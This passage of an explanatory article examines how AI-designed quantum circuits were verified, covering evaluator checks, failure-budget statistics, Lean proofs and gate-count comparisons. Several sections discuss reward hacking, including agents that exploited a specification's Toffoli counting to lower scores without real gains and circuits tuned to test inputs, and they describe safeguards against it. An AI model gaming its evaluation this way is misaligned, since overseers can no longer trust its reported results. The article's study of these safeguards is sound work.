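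| Hadamard, then immediate measurement and reset | Clears the qubit and may reverse the sign at random | Yes |
| Hadamard alone | Gives two basis states | No |
| Direct measurement of a data qubit | No visible effect | Yes, but the test would be misleading |

Hadamard gates in the middle of a calculation break the method because each one can double the number of strings the program has to follow. Fifty of them could produce more than a quadrillion strings.

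Direct measurement is more dangerous because it would destroy a superposition the algorithm needs, and no test on single strings would reveal the damage. On a single string, it just reads out a bit, so the simulated run looks perfect. The rules therefore have to forbid direct measurement. Khattar and colleagues' gate set allows a measurement only immediately after a Hadamard. It also has a reset, meant for qubits that the circuit has already returned to 0.

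Complete algorithms usually fall outside these rules. Shor's algorithm begins with Hadamard gates on many qubits and ends with a quantum Fourier transform, which also creates superpositions. The method can therefore check point addition but not the whole attack on an elliptic-curve key. Khattar and colleagues faced the same limit with a chemistry benchmark, so they simulated the part that fits the rules and used formulas to calculate the resources for the rest.

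The rules also restrict what Claude could find. If a more efficient circuit for one of the tasks relied on interference partway through, this kind of evaluator couldn't score it. Shirobokov and colleagues avoid this limit by using proofs instead of simulation. For arithmetic the restriction is fairly mild, because the permitted gates can perform any classical calculation.

### Three checks, and why they are enough

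According to 林, the evaluator checks three things at the end of a run:

1. The output qubits hold the right answer. The public code includes reference functions, ordinary programs that calculate what the answer should be.
2. The phase is right. For plain arithmetic this means that every input ends with the same sign.
3. Every ancilla is back at 0.

A test of ordinary software would stop after the first check, but a quantum circuit also has to work on superpositions, which the evaluator never simulates. The first check is still relevant to superpositions because quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a circuit acts on each term of a superposition as if that term were alone and keeps its amplitude unchanged.

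Suppose a circuit C should turn each string x into f(x), and suppose it passes all three checks on every possible x. Then C turns |x⟩|0⟩ into |f(x)⟩|0⟩, where the second part stands for the ancillas. Now give it a superposition in which each string x has some amplitude αₓ. By linearity,

C (Σ αₓ |x⟩|0⟩) = Σ αₓ |f(x)⟩|0⟩

The right-hand side is exactly what a perfect circuit would produce, so no further checks are needed. The output check guarantees that each x is paired with the correct string f(x), and the phase check guarantees that no αₓ has changed sign. The ancilla check guarantees that every term ends with the same |0⟩, so the ancillas hold no information about x and the algorithm can reuse them.

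A minus sign on every input would be harmless, because only differences in phase affect later measurements. In some tasks, the phase should depend on the input. One of Khattar and colleagues' benchmarks, which is for simulating the electric forces between particles, shifts the phase by an amount that depends on 1/√x. For that benchmark, the program compares the final phase with the intended one.

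A weaker version of the argument covers circuits that are wrong on a few inputs. Khattar and colleagues show that if a fraction ε of test runs fails, the circuit's output is within 2√ε of the correct state. The probability of any later measurement result can then shift by at most that distance, so a failure rate of 0.01% allows a shift of up to two percentage points. The bound assumes that the tests draw inputs with the same probabilities as the algorithm's superposition, and that the circuit sends different inputs to different states.

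### Two circuits with the right numbers and the wrong behavior

A small circuit shows what goes wrong without the second and third checks. It adds 1 to a two-bit number, wrapping from 3 to 0, and needs only two gates. A CNOT flips the high bit if the low bit is 1, then a NOT flips the low bit.

One faulty version, the wrong-sign circuit, starts with a stray CZ gate on the two bits. The other, the dirty-ancilla circuit, copies the low bit into an ancilla w, uses w to control the flip of the high bit, flips the low bit, and leaves w as it is.

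| Input | Correct circuit | Wrong-sign circuit | Dirty-ancilla circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (00) | +01 | +01 | +01, w = 0 |
| 1 (01) | +10 | +10 | +10, w = 1 |
| 2 (10) | +11 | +11 | +11, w = 0 |
| 3 (11) | +00 | −00 | +00, w = 1 |

All three circuits give the right number for every input, so all three would pass a check of the output alone.

To see the harm, start with an equal superposition of the four numbers, each with amplitude 1/2. Adding 1 moves every number along by one place, so the correct circuit leaves this superposition as it was. Next, apply a Hadamard gate to each of the two qubits and measure them. The amplitude of the result 00 is half the sum of the four amplitudes:

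(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 2 = 1

So the measurement gives 00 every time. For each other result, two of the amplitudes enter the sum with a minus sign, and the sum is zero.

With the wrong-sign circuit, one of the four amplitudes is −1/2. The amplitude of 00 drops to 1/2, so its probability, which is the square of the amplitude, drops to 1/4. The other three results also have a probability of 1/4 each, so the measurement gives a random result when it should always give 00.

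With the dirty-ancilla circuit, all four amplitudes are still +1/2, but w splits them into two groups. The numbers 1 and 3 go with w = 0, and 0 and 2 go with w = 1. Amplitudes can add up or cancel only if the rest of the machine is in the same state, so amplitudes from different groups can't combine. Each group gives 00 an amplitude of (1/2 + 1/2) / 2 = 1/2, which is a probability of 1/4, so the total probability of 00 is 1/2. The rest of the time the result is 01.

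Repairing this circuit would take only a CNOT from the low bit to w and a NOT on w, because w always holds the opposite of the new low bit. In a real circuit, the cleanup can take many Toffolis, so there is a reward for skipping it.

The phase check rejects the wrong-sign circuit only on input 3. The ancilla check rejects the dirty-ancilla circuit on inputs 1 and 3. If a tester tried only inputs 0 and 2, both faulty circuits would pass all three checks.

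### When measurement results are random

Clearing an ancilla by measurement complicates the check, because the result is random even if the input is a single string. A circuit may contain a great many of these measurements, and what it does afterwards depends on the results.

Khattar and colleagues' simulator deals with this by tossing a coin. Suppose an ancilla w holds "a and b", and the circuit is about to clear it:

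1. The program picks a result r, either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A real measurement would have the same odds.
2. If r and w are both 1, the program reverses the sign it is storing.
3. It sets w to 0 and carries on. If r is 1, the next step in a correct circuit is a CZ gate on a and b.

For example, when a = b = 1, w is 1. If r is 0, nothing changes the sign. If r is 1, the measurement reverses the sign and the CZ reverses it back. Either way, the run ends with a plus sign.

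If the designer left out the CZ, the run would end with a minus sign whenever r is 1, so the phase check would fail half the time on such inputs. If several corrections are missing in one run, each flips the sign independently with probability one half, so the combined sign is still wrong half the time. The chance that ten runs on affected inputs all miss the mistake is 1 in 1,024.

On his blog, Gidney calls the same technique fuzzing, a programmer's term for testing with random data. He also suggests letting testers set the measurement results by hand to make sure they reach particular corner cases. Simulators that handled only Toffoli-type gates could not run these measurements, so designers had to choose between easy testing and the more efficient way of clearing ancillas.

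A circuit could also fail to return an ancilla to 0 and then reset it, so a check of the ancilla's final value would find nothing wrong. On a real quantum computer, the information lost in the reset would still damage the computation. When a circuit resets a qubit that holds a 1, Khattar and colleagues' simulator therefore reverses the sign at random, which makes the phase check fail in about half of those runs.

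*Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) checks every possible set of measurement results for a small circuit from quantum chemistry, rather than a random sample. A circuit with m measurements has 2^m such sets, but at each measurement the paper's evaluator confirms that both results lead to the same state after correction, so it needs to follow only one of them. The evaluator also runs through every basis state, in batches of about 17 million.

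Larger circuits can be checked by mathematical proof. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, used Gu and colleagues' design process to produce circuits that calculate the payoff of financial contracts. One of these circuits has 300 input qubits, far too many for an exhaustive test. Sharma and Lau prove that it does its integer arithmetic correctly for every input and every set of measurement results, with clean ancillas and no leftover signs.

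### How independent is the evaluator?

Gu and colleagues call their evaluator independent, which according to 林 means that it is separate from Claude and applies fixed rules. This is useful because Claude's own opinion of a circuit doesn't affect the score. But the evaluator came from the same team that reports the gains, and Claude repeatedly revised its designs to improve their scores.

The danger in such a setup is reward hacking, in which a search improves its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a search that keeps the best-scoring circuits will keep a wrong one if it passes the check and scores better than the correct ones.

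In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026), Crichigno and Flammia of the quantum software company Phasecraft used Claude to write evaluators for three circuit-design problems, then had Claude-based agents compete on the problems. The first draft of one evaluator compared only the phases of a circuit, so a circuit could have skipped its uncomputation, halving the resources it needed, and still passed. They found the mistake before the competition by testing the evaluator on deliberately broken circuits. Another evaluator also had errors in its first version, which they found when they tried to reproduce published results.

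The study's evaluator checks outputs, phases and ancillas, and by the linearity argument these criteria are sufficient. This rules out the kind of gap that Crichigno and Flammia found, but the program that applies the criteria could still have a bug. A bug in the gate counter would matter as much as one in the simulator, because a search for circuits with low gate counts would tend to use any gate that the counter missed.

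The usual safeguard is to test the evaluator itself. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* compares its fast simulator with a full quantum simulation on small versions of the circuit and adds four negative controls. Crichigno and Flammia also freeze the evaluator before the search starts and attach its digital fingerprint to every score. Any change to the evaluator invalidates all the old scores.

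If the rules allow a few failures, a search can also find a circuit that happens to do well on the test inputs and worse on others. Crichigno and Flammia say this has already happened with circuits from ECDSA.Fail, a public competition in which more than 100 people and their AI agents worked on point addition (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026, *ECDSA.Fail*).

Khattar and colleagues make this kind of tuning difficult in their own competition by deriving the test inputs from the circuit. Their program computes a hash, a number that changes completely if even one byte of the circuit file changes, and uses it to generate the inputs. A contestant who adjusts a circuit to suit one set of inputs therefore gets a new set. The contestant could still keep adding useless gates until the hash happened to produce easy inputs, so the organizers mix a secret number into the hash.

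林's account of the Claude study mentions no such safeguard, but the test program is public, so anyone can look up how it chooses its inputs.

Even a flawless evaluator checks only the specified task. In the ECDSA.Fail contest, one of the two points to be added is ordinary classical data, but an efficient version of Shor's algorithm must select that point in superposition. Long and colleagues adapted the contest's best circuit to do this, which added only 11 qubits but increased the number of Toffolis by 30%.

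Sharma and Lau prove that the circuit follows its integer formula, but the proof doesn't show whether the formula matches the contract. They estimate separately that, under the price model they assume, the formula is off by more than the permitted amount in about 6 of every 100 million cases.

### What outsiders can rerun

According to 林, the public code contains the task descriptions, the reference functions, the circuits and the test programs. It also includes a results file, where "OK" beside a circuit means that the team's own evaluator accepted it. An outsider can rerun the evaluator to check these results. This would reveal a wrong entry in the file, but a bug in the evaluator would produce the same wrong result again.

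Testing the circuits on new inputs in a simulator that someone else wrote would be a much stronger check. Such a simulator is fairly easy to write because the rules for following bits and signs are simple, and Khattar and colleagues have released theirs as open-source software. Someone would have to translate the circuits into its format or write a program that reads the study's format. The reference functions are even easier to check, since they are classical code and other software can calculate the same sums.

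In March 2026, Google announced its own circuits for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography but kept them secret for security reasons. It published the simulator and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that let outsiders verify that the circuits had passed the tests without seeing them. Outsiders couldn't look for flaws in the design or try the circuits on their own inputs, but they can do both with Claude's circuits. Repeating the search that produced Claude's circuits is harder, because it takes access to the model and a good deal of computing power.

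## How much could the checks have missed?

According to 林, who read the public test code, the evaluator runs each point-addition circuit on 100,000 random inputs and accepts it if at most 20 runs (0.02%) fail any of the three checks.

A point on a 256-bit curve has about 10^77 possible values, so 100,000 random tests cover almost none of them. The tests still give a good estimate of how often a circuit fails, because the estimate's accuracy depends on the number of tests, not the number of possible inputs. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Only a test of every input or a mathematical proof could show that the circuit never fails.

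### What a pass implies

If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of its inputs, the chance that N random tests all succeed is (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to 5% gives an ε of about 3/N, which for 100,000 tests is 3 in 100,000. If the true failure rate were higher than that, all the tests would succeed less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 3 in 100,000 a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

If the test allows 20 failures, the calculation has to add up the chances of getting 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20:

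Σ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)^(N−j) = 0.05, with j running from 0 to 20

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j tests fail. The solution is about 29 in 100,000, so a circuit that barely passes could have a true failure rate almost 50% higher than the rule's 20 in 100,000.

The same formula gives the chance that a circuit with a known failure rate gets through:

| True failures per 100,000 inputs | Chance of passing the test |
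|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% |
| 15 | 92% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 25 | 19% |
| 30 | 3.5% |
| 40 | 0.04% |
| 100 | effectively zero |

These chances are for one circuit tested once. Claude's search tested many candidates and kept the ones with the best scores, which gives slightly faulty circuits more chances to pass by luck. If the search produced 50 different candidates that each fail on 30 in 100,000 inputs, and tested each on fresh inputs, there is an 83% chance that at least one would pass. But a circuit that fails on 1 input in 1,000 would have essentially no chance of passing, even if the search tried a billion of them.

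To guard against lucky passes in their competition, Khattar and colleagues require far more than 95% certainty. They allow only a 1 in 2^128 chance that a circuit passes with a failure rate above the stated bound. By that standard, 100,000 tests with no failures would put the failure rate below about 89 in 100,000, and 20 failures would put it below about 146 in 100,000. So even an extremely cautious reader can conclude that any circuit that passed the point-addition test is right on more than 99.8% of random inputs, provided that the evaluator works and nobody tuned the circuit to the test inputs.

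More tests would give a more precise figure. If the true rate is 20 in 100,000, ten million new inputs would produce about 2,000 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 4%. Khattar and colleagues' simulator processes 60 billion instructions per second on one processor core. If a point-addition circuit has 50 million instructions, the ten million tests would take a little over two hours.

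### Whether the test inputs are the right ones

All of these figures assume that the tests draw each input with the same probability it has in the algorithm's superposition, as Khattar and colleagues' bound requires.

For example, suppose a circuit takes 32-bit numbers and fails on every number below 1,000. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, so 100,000 tests on uniformly random inputs would miss the fault about 98% of the time. The fault would rarely matter in an algorithm that uses all the numbers equally often, but in one that mostly uses numbers below 1,000, the circuit would fail on most of its inputs despite passing every test.

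Random inputs seem a reasonable way to test point addition. An attack on an elliptic-curve key uses the circuit to add points to a running total. After a few additions, the total is a superposition of an enormous number of points. The difficult step is inverting the difference between two x-coordinates, and these differences have no obvious pattern that would make the hard cases more common in the attack than in the tests. The earliest additions are an exception, because the total has only a few possible values. A designer can test those values directly and choose a different starting point if any of them fail.

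Some failures are too rare for random tests to find. The usual formula for adding two points doesn't work if the points are equal, or if their sum is the "point at infinity", which plays the role of zero. The circuits in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* leave out these cases, as older designs do, because they almost never come up. When a given point is added to a total, only a few of the 10^77 possible totals make the formula fail, so 100,000 random tests would almost certainly find none of them. A quantum computer running the algorithm would be just as unlikely to be affected.

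### How the designs use their failure budgets

Khattar and colleagues mention three ways to simplify a circuit within an allowed failure rate: dropping carries that rarely matter, shortening registers, and limiting the number of rounds in a loop. Claude's circuit for modular inversion limits the number of rounds.

The circuit is based on divsteps, which Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published in 2019. The method works on two numbers, f and g, and a counter. At the start, f is the modulus, g is the number to invert and the counter is 1. In its original version, each round does one of three things:

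- If g is even, it halves g and adds 1 to the counter.
- If g is odd and the counter is positive, it replaces f with g and g with half of (g − old f), and changes the counter from c to 1 − c.
- If g is odd and the counter is zero or negative, it replaces g with half of (g + f) and adds 1 to the counter.

The calculation has finished when g reaches 0, and any further rounds leave it there. For example, with a modulus of 7 and a starting value of 2, g goes through 2, 1, −3, −1 and 0, which takes four rounds. Other starting values take longer:

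| Number to invert, modulo 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds until g is 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

A quantum circuit can't stop early, so it needs six rounds to handle every number modulo 7. A five-round circuit would be smaller, but it would get 5 and 6 wrong.

That would be a bad choice for such small numbers, because a third of the inputs would fail. For 256-bit numbers, the inputs that need the most rounds are much rarer. 林 reports a proof that the worst case is 590 rounds, but Claude's circuit has only 533. Any input that needs more counts against the failure budget.

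This shortcut removes 57 rounds, or just under 10%. Someone who couldn't accept these failures could put the rounds back, which would make this part of the circuit about 11% longer and might require a few more qubits to record the additional steps. That difference is too small to explain a gain of several times over an older circuit.

The failure budget saves qubits in the Reed-Solomon decoder, which is part of a quantum optimization algorithm called DQI (decoded quantum interferometry). Antipov reports that Claude ran 403 million simulations to measure how much memory the decoder needs, and found that storing one exceptional intermediate value is nearly always enough. The circuit reserves 19 qubits for that value, while a design for the worst case would need hundreds. About one run in 10,000 needs more space and fails, which the task's rules allow.

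At a failure rate of one in 10,000, 403 million simulations would contain about 40,000 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 1%. A test with 100,000 runs would contain only about 10 failures and would be much less precise. But the decoder's inputs are patterns of errors, and if DQI produces difficult patterns more often than the simulations did, the real failure rate will be higher than one in 10,000, however many simulations Claude ran.

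A fixed limit on failures also affects which circuits a search selects. A circuit with 19 failures still passes the point-addition test, and the score doesn't count failures, so shortcuts that use up most of the allowance can improve the score. In some of their benchmarks, Khattar and colleagues instead calculate how often a user would have to repeat the algorithm because of failures, and include those repetitions in the score. A shortcut then improves the score only if it saves more than the extra repetitions add.

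### What a few failures do to a superposition

A classical program that fails on 0.02% of its inputs is right the other 99.98% of the time. A quantum circuit works on all the inputs in a superposition at once, so the failing ones are part of every run. The limit of 2√ε on the damage, which Khattar and colleagues prove, comes from four steps:

1. Split the superposition into the inputs that the circuit handles correctly and the ones on which it fails. The failing inputs have a total probability of ε. Probabilities are squares of amplitudes, so the failing part is a vector of length √ε.
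2. On the correct part, the real circuit and a perfect one give the same result, so any difference comes from the failing part.
3. The real circuit turns the failing part into some vector of length √ε, and the perfect circuit turns it into another. This step assumes that the real circuit never sends two different inputs to the same state.
4. Two vectors of length √ε differ by at most 2√ε. They differ by that much if they point in opposite directions, which happens if the circuit gets the sign wrong on every failing input.

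If measurements inside the circuit cause some of the failures, ε is the chance of failure over both the random inputs and the random measurement results.

For a failure rate of 0.02%, 2√ε is about 0.028, so the probability of any later measurement result can change by at most 2.8 percentage points. For the 95% upper bound of 0.029%, the limit is 3.4 points. These limits are much larger than the failure rates because of the square root.

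An algorithm that uses the circuit k times can accumulate errors. Replacing one perfect circuit with a real one changes the final state by at most 2√ε, where ε is the failure rate, because later steps can't enlarge an existing error. Replacing all k circuits therefore changes it by at most 2k√ε. At a failure rate of 0.02%, this limit passes 1 at 36 uses and no longer guarantees anything, since a probability can't change by more than 1.

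In practice, the damage should usually be much smaller. The wrong-sign adder in the earlier example failed on one input in four, which cut the probability of the right measurement result from 1 to 1/4. If a fraction ε of inputs fail, that probability is (1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.02%, it is 99.92%, a loss of 0.08 percentage points compared with the limit of 2.8.

The algorithm would reach the limit only if it finished with a measurement that compares the failing inputs, as a group, with all the others. Such a measurement might give a particular result 51.4% of the time with a perfect circuit and 48.6% with the faulty one. But there is no reason for a real algorithm to single out the numbers that happen to need more than 533 rounds.

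A simple model of the typical case assumes that each failing input ends up in some unrelated state and never contributes to the right answer. Each use then multiplies the amplitude of the right answer by 1 − ε, so after k uses its probability is (1 − ε)^(2k) times what it should be. For an algorithm that would otherwise always succeed, with a failure rate of 0.02%, the losses in percentage points are:

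| Uses of the circuit | Largest possible loss, from 2k√ε | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 28 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 85 | 1.2 |
| 100 | no guarantee | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | 33 |

The failure budget is therefore harmless for an algorithm that uses the circuit a few dozen times, unless the failures combine in a very unlucky way. With a thousand uses, failures at that level would spoil about a third of the runs even in the typical case, so the designer would need a stricter limit.

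How much a spoiled run matters depends on the application. An ordinary computer can quickly check whether a recovered elliptic-curve key is right, so a bad run can simply be repeated. It can also check how good a proposed solution to an optimization problem is. A spoiled run matters more when calculating a molecule's energy, because there may be no independent way to tell that the answer is slightly off.

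The analysis also bounds the harm from faults that the tests miss. Suppose a bug affects one input in a million. The 100,000 tests would miss it about 90% of the time, but a single use of the faulty circuit would change later probabilities by at most 0.2 percentage points, and typically by far less. If the test inputs are representative and the evaluator is sound, the tests can miss only rare faults, which do little damage unless the algorithm uses the circuit very many times.

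### What Claude's Lean proof covers

According to 林, Claude's Lean proof about modular inversion shows that 590 rounds are always enough and that the circuit can recover which path a round took from the numbers it still holds.

These results hold for every input, including the rare ones that random tests would miss. This is especially useful for the recovery rules, because Claude's first attempts at them worked on small examples but not in general.

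But the proof's documentation says the proof doesn't cover the full quantum circuit or its resource counts. The code that turns the formulas into gates could still use a register that is one bit too short, or leave out a phase correction. The proof also guarantees the result after 590 rounds, not 533, and the documentation mentions no theorem about how many inputs need more than 533. The evidence that the finished circuit works on nearly all inputs therefore comes from the random tests.

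The proof and the tests complement each other. A mistake in translating formulas into gates usually affects a large share of inputs, so 100,000 tests are likely to find it. A flaw in the mathematics might show up only for unusual numbers, and the proof covers those. Neither protects against a bug in the gate counter.

### Proving the whole circuit and its cost

Shirobokov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere at Google went much further in November 2026. They built a Lean library for writing quantum programs. Researchers first write a formal specification of what a program must do and how to count the resources it uses. Gemini 4 agents then write the program and its proofs, and a separate verifier checks them.

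The agents work in teams, which share finished proofs through a wiki and discuss unproved ideas at "conferences". In three scientific applications, about 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences, and 15% from other teams' wiki entries and Lean files. A team can safely build on another team's result without reviewing it, because Lean has already checked the proof.

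For most of the tasks, the cost is a product of qubits and gates, much like the score in the Claude study:

| Task | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Arcsine, a basic numerical function | 290-fold |
| How fusion fuel slows down charged particles | 11.8-fold |
| A light-driven reaction in a molecule with 47 nuclei | 8.22-fold |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 2.49-fold |

The group also reduced the expected number of search rounds in a parallel version of Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, by a factor of up to 2.57.

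The molecule simulation takes 5,616 qubits just to represent the 47 nuclei and 187 electrons. The program has to reproduce one femtosecond of their motion with an error of at most 0.01 for every possible starting state. A simulator that follows single strings of bits can't test this, because the motion creates superpositions. A proof can cover all starting states, so nobody has to assume that a set of test inputs is representative. Lean has checked that the program's error stays within the limit, so that finding doesn't rest on a statistical estimate.

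The older circuit prepared a superposition with a different weight for each nucleus, which takes careful arithmetic. One improvement in this program is to prepare an equal superposition over all the unit charges instead. A nucleus with a charge of 6 attracts an electron just as six unit charges in the same place would, so the new circuit assigns six of the terms to that nucleus.

Shirobokov and colleagues found that numerical tests followed by a formal proof work well when a classical computer can simulate the circuits, as with arcsine. The tests quickly eliminate bad candidates, and the proof covers the inputs the tests didn't reach.

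A proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Some of the agents exploited how the specification counted Toffoli gates, which lowered the official count without improving the circuit. Lean accepted their proofs because they were valid under the specification as written. The researchers and agent teams had to find these loopholes and rewrite the specifications. The separate verifier and criticism from other teams caught more ordinary failures, such as broken proofs and inaccurate resource estimates from candidates that had bypassed the Lean checks on the agents' side.

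People also have to make sure that a specification covers everything that matters. If the specification required only the right output, an agent could validly prove that the dirty-ancilla adder is correct.

*Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) describes another Lean framework for AI-written quantum algorithms, designed to keep that human work manageable. People review the problem statement and the model of the machine, including which operations the model treats as basic, and Lean checks the rest. AI agents proved nine algorithms this way, and once people had audited the shared framework, less than 1% of the code needed human review.

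A proof also doesn't test the physical model it starts from. For the enzyme, Shirobokov and colleagues use a fixed model with 63 electrons in 58 orbitals. The program provably estimates that model's energies to the required accuracy, but chemists have to judge whether the model describes the real enzyme well enough. The researchers' specifications don't yet cover error correction, qubit routing or the physical layout of the machine.

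Strict specifications can also make a circuit use more resources than it needs. The specification for the light-driven reaction required the agents' circuits to give the right result even for starting states that can't occur in nature because they break the rules for how identical particles behave. Shirobokov and colleagues kept this requirement to match the older circuit they were comparing against. By contrast, the rules for point addition let Claude ignore a few inputs that can occur.

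## How large were the gains, and compared with what?

The size of a gain depends on the older circuit as much as on Claude's. Křelina, in *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, reports that the combined cost, meaning the Toffoli count times the peak qubit count, fell by factors ranging from about four to more than 9,100. This table gives the reported figures for five of the eight tasks:

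| Task | Used for | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation step of the HHL algorithm | Solving large systems of linear equations | 32-fold gain |
| Gaussian function (the bell curve) | Numerical computation | 39-fold gain |
| Reed-Solomon decoder | DQI, a quantum optimization algorithm | Toffolis down from about 5.1 million to 440,000 |
| Decoder for Hermitian codes | Correcting errors in longer codes | Qubits down from about 190,000 to under 2,400 |
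| Point addition | Attacking elliptic-curve keys | About 17 times fewer Toffolis, but 12% more qubits, than the most compact earlier circuit |

The Hermitian figures come from Křelina and the point-addition figures from Antipov. Other press accounts of the preprint give the numbers in the first three rows. Antipov says the gate count in the most resource-intensive part of the Reed-Solomon decoder fell about 12-fold, which is consistent with the drop from 5.1 million to 440,000, a factor of 11.6.

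The 9,100-fold gain is in qubit count multiplied by Toffoli count, so it doesn't mean that a machine can be 9,100 times smaller. The decoder for Hermitian codes uses about 79 times fewer qubits than before. If this is the task with the 9,100-fold gain, its Toffoli count must also have fallen about 115-fold, because 79 × 115 is about 9,100.

### Where the gains come from

According to Křelina, the improvements came mostly from new algorithmic structures rather than from trimming individual gates. The Reed-Solomon decoder shows how much the choice of algorithm matters.

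A decoder locates errors using a list of check values, which are all zero if the data has no errors. The earlier circuit did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides one polynomial by another, then the divisor by the remainder, and so on. The number of divisions and the length of each depend on the check values. In a superposition, some branches may be finishing one division while others are halfway through the next, so the circuit needs controlled operations for every position a branch could have reached.

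Claude's choice, the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm, looks for the shortest rule that predicts each check value from the ones before it. For the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the rule is to add the previous two values and keep the remainder after dividing by 2. The algorithm takes one value per round, tests its current rule, and corrects the rule if the prediction is wrong. Six check values always take six rounds, regardless of their values. The circuit still needs controls for the corrections, but all branches are always in the same round.

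The 12-fold reduction applies to the part of the decoder that uses the most Toffoli gates, so the reduction for a complete program is smaller. If that part used 90% of a program's Toffolis, a 12-fold cut would leave 10% + 7.5% = 17.5% of the original total, a 5.7-fold reduction.

Křelina also mentions replacing conditional arithmetic with swaps that route data to the right place. Suppose a circuit has to add a number a to x if a control qubit k is 1, and to y if k is 0. The obvious circuit contains two controlled additions. A better one swaps x and y if k is 0, adds a to whatever is now in the first position, and swaps them back.

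For 256-bit numbers and the simple adders described earlier, the counts are:

| Method | Toffolis | Peak qubits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controlled additions | 1,022 | 1,280 | 1.31 million |
| Swap, add, swap back | 767 | 1,024 | 0.79 million |

Each controlled swap of two 256-bit numbers takes 256 Toffolis, but the addition between the swaps needs no control, so it takes 255 Toffolis instead of 511 and uses 256 fewer ancillas. Combined resource use falls by 40% in this small example, with no change to the adder.

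### Recovering lost steps in modular inversion

The new design for modular inversion also relies on a change of structure. Gu and colleagues say that divsteps, the classical method it uses, was previously impractical for reversible integer arithmetic. Each round of divsteps updates the numbers f and g and a counter in one of three ways, and reversing the round requires a way to tell which one was used.

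Sometimes the values after a round show which kind of round it was, so the circuit doesn't need to record it. In the earlier example, which inverts 2 modulo 7, f starts at 7, g at 2 and the counter at 1. The first round halves g and raises the counter to 2. The other two kinds of round never leave the counter above 1, so the round must have been a halving.

The second round is harder. It ends with f = 1, g = −3 and a counter of −1. These values could have come from any of three starting points:

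- f = 1 and g = −6, by halving g.
- f = 1 and g = −7, by adding f and halving.
- f = 7 and g = 1, by moving g into f's place and halving the difference.

The last one happened, but the three final values alone aren't enough to show that. Claude's circuit stores some of these choices and recovers the rest from other values it still holds.

A designer can vary how many choices the circuit stores, which gives a family of circuits, some with fewer qubits and some with fewer Toffoli gates. A single improvement factor can't describe such a family well, and the 17-fold figure for point addition compares only one of its circuits with one earlier design.

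### Luo and colleagues' compact circuit

The comparison behind the 17-fold figure appears to be with Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*, whose design has the fewest qubits of the earlier circuits. Antipov doesn't name the earlier circuit, but the numbers match. For an n-bit curve, Luo and colleagues need

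3n + 6⌊log₂ n⌋ + 19

logical qubits, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 256 bits this is 768 + 48 + 19 = 835, and the 935 in Claude's circuit is 12% more. Their Toffoli count is about 1,051n², or 68.9 million for 256 bits, which is 17 times Claude's four million.

Some comparisons with Claude's circuit list this design at 838 qubits and about 70 million Toffolis. The Toffoli count looks rounded. Luo and colleagues' own qubit figure is 835, and the three additional qubits might come from a recount or from counting a few control qubits. The difference is less than 0.4%, too small to affect any of the conclusions.

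Luo and colleagues save qubits in ways that use many Toffolis. Their inversion circuit follows the Euclidean algorithm, in which some numbers shrink as others grow, so a growing number can be stored in the qubits that a shrinking one frees. Proos and Zalka proposed this idea in 2003. But the boundary between the two numbers depends on the input, so the circuit has to store their lengths and use them to control where each addition, subtraction or swap happens.

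Another saving comes from a measurement during division. The circuit replaces y with y/x. Once it has computed the quotient, the old y is redundant, because multiplying the quotient by x recovers it. The circuit therefore applies Hadamards to the old y and measures it, which frees a 256-qubit register. It then has to compute y again to repair the signs that the measurement changed.

Inversion takes up to 229n² Toffolis, or 15 million for a 256-bit number. Four passes through that circuit, forwards or backwards, would account for 916n² of the 1,051n² Toffolis in the formula for point addition. So most of the Toffolis that Claude's circuit avoids are in the inversion step, where it uses a completely different method.

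Luo and colleagues write that several parts of their circuit might still be built with substantially fewer gates, and they suggest using AI-assisted evolutionary search to find better arithmetic circuits. Their design was therefore a weak baseline for Toffoli count, though it was a strong one for qubit count.

### Why the 17-fold figure is only part of the picture

Schrottenloher, another researcher working on elliptic-curve attacks, published a design in 2026 that makes the opposite choice, with 1,446 qubits but only about 1.9 million Toffolis per point addition. Luo and colleagues' comparison of complete attacks gives a rough check on that number. It lists 2^25.78 Toffolis, or 57.6 million, for Schrottenloher's design and 1.98 billion for Luo and colleagues' own, which is equivalent to about 28 point additions. Dividing 57.6 million by 28 gives 2.06 million. This is slightly above 1.9 million,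 probably because the total for a complete attack also includes table lookups.

These are the combined costs of the three circuits:

| Design | Peak qubits | Toffolis per addition | Combined cost | Compared with Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | about 70 million | 58.5 billion | 15.6 times as high |
| Claude | 935 | 4,006,673 | 3.75 billion | 1 |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | about 1.9 million | 2.75 billion | 27% lower |

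On the study's combined score, where lower is better, Claude's circuit scores about 16 times lower than Luo and colleagues' but about 36% higher than Schrottenloher's, which is the best of the three.

It is still useful, because neither of the others has both fewer qubits and fewer Toffolis. All three circuits in the table are on what engineers call the trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier, meaning that no available alternative has fewer of one without having more of the other.

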